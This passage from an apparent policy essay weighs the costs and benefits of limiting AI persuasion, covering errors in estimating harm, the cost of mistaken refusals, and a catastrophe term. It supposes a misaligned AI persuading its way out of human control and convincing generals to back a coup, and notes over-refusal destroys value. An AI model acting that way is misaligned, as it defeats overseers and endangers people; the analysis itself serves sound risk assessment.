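### Three common errors

Counting all AI persuasion as new harm means setting *c* to zero, which makes any limit look twice as good as it does at *c* = 0.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) avoids this mistake for cyberattacks by starting from the number that already happen, then estimating how many more AI makes possible and how often those extra attempts succeed. The success rate has to be estimated carefully, because AI may attract less skilled attackers who usually fail. An assessor of scams could likewise estimate how many extra conversations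 AI makes possible and how many of those end in theft. The paper warns that its method could break down if the number of attacks comes to depend on AI's capabilities instead of the number of attackers.

Ignoring switching has the same effect on the sum, because *s* and *c* enter it in the same way. With either error alone, the multiple would be 75 and the broad limit would still fail. Someone who made both errors would get 37.5 and wrongly conclude that the limit's gains outweigh its losses.

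The worst error is to assume that nothing is lost when a model refuses. That sets *b* to zero, so any limit that prevents any harm passes. Developers are prone to this error because mistaken refusals rarely make the news. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that safety is easy if it is the only goal, since a system that is never built can't harm anyone. It aims to block misuse while keeping the benefits of the same capability.

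Opponents of limits can make the opposite mistakes. They may assume that every attacker will switch, or count the whole value of an honest conversation as lost even when the user could have got most of it elsewhere, as a parent could from a vaccine brochure. *B* should therefore leave out any benefit that users would still get under the limit, just as *c* removes the harm that would still happen. If honest users could get half the benefit another way, the broad limit would need a multiple of 75 instead of 150.

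### Adding the risk of catastrophe

None of this includes the chance that a misaligned system persuades its way out of human control. With that included, the net gain from a limit is:

*H*[*r*(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)*D* − *bNB*] + (*p* − *o*)*L*

*H* is the number of harmful conversations, and *L* is the loss in a catastrophe. The limit lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *p* because it weakens misaligned systems, and raises it by *o* because it weakens oversight, including debate.

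In a country of 300 million people with one harmful conversation per person per year, the broad limit would lose $6 billion a year at $50 and $1, because it prevents $10 of harm and destroys $30 of good for each harmful conversation. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) prices a catastrophe using the value people ordinarily place on avoiding a risk of death. That value implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, or $10 million per life. If a catastrophe killed everyone in the country, *L* would be $3,000 trillion.

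The broad limit would then break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by one in 500,000 for each year in force. Even the sceptical assessor in the earlier estimate, whose invented inputs gave a total reduction of one in 200,000, would have reason to accept it for two and a half years. The in-between assessor, whose estimate was one in 800, would accept it for centuries. When *L* is this large, the scams, vaccine questions and bank complaints hardly affect the result.

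But *o* is in the same term, so *L* multiplies it too. Suppose the in-between assessor, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, thinks that losing debate would raise it to 10.2 per cent. That increase of one in 500 is larger than the reduction of one in 800. The limit would then make a catastrophe more likely by about one in 1,300, and the enormous *L* would count against the limit.

*p* and *o* also tend to rise together, because extending a limit to the models inside a laboratory both protects the staff and weakens the debaters.

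### Whether a small probability should decide

The case for letting the risk of catastrophe dominate the calculation doesn't depend on unusual ethical views. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified without giving any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. They reject one prominent argument, based on the value of the distant future, as a guide for democracies because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

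Refusing to count small probabilities also causes problems. Fanaticism, as philosophers use the word, means preferring a tiny chance of something enormously valuable to a modest certainty. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must turn down trade-offs that seem attractive. For example, swapping a sure gain for a 99.9 per cent chance of one a thousand times larger looks sensible, and so does each further swap on similar terms. After 10,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is about one in 22,000. Anyone who rejects that gamble has to say which swap was the mistake.

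The main objection is that nobody knows *p* or *o* nearly well enough. In the worked case, a difference of two in a million decides the result, while the assessors' estimates of the reduction differed by a factor of 12,000. An advocate could justify any restriction by asserting a *p* that sounds small enough, and an opponent could block it by asserting an *o*. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, acknowledges the huge uncertainty in Jones's inputs but says that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem. That is right about studying the question, but it is less help to someone who has to approve or reject a particular limit this year.

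Others doubt the danger itself. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing power by military force would be much harder for an AI than many in the field suggest, and that safety advocates should concentrate on nearer threats, whose remedies would often reduce the larger ones too. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* asked what catastrophic thing an AI would convince people of that human advisers wouldn't have anyway. The commenter is applying *c* to the catastrophic term, which people usually forget to do. Linch's definition of persuasion suggests a possible answer, because it includes changing what people think others will do, such as convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. Human plotters do this too, but an AI that advised every general could do it to all of them at once.

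A large *L* is a good reason to spend money on reducing the risk, but not necessarily on a persuasion limit. Jones's higher figure, 5 per cent of GDP a year, depends on how effective the spending is. If a developer could reduce the risk by the same amount by having a second system check the advice its staff receive, for less than $6 billion a year and without weakening debate, the broad limit would be a poor choice however bad the catastrophe.
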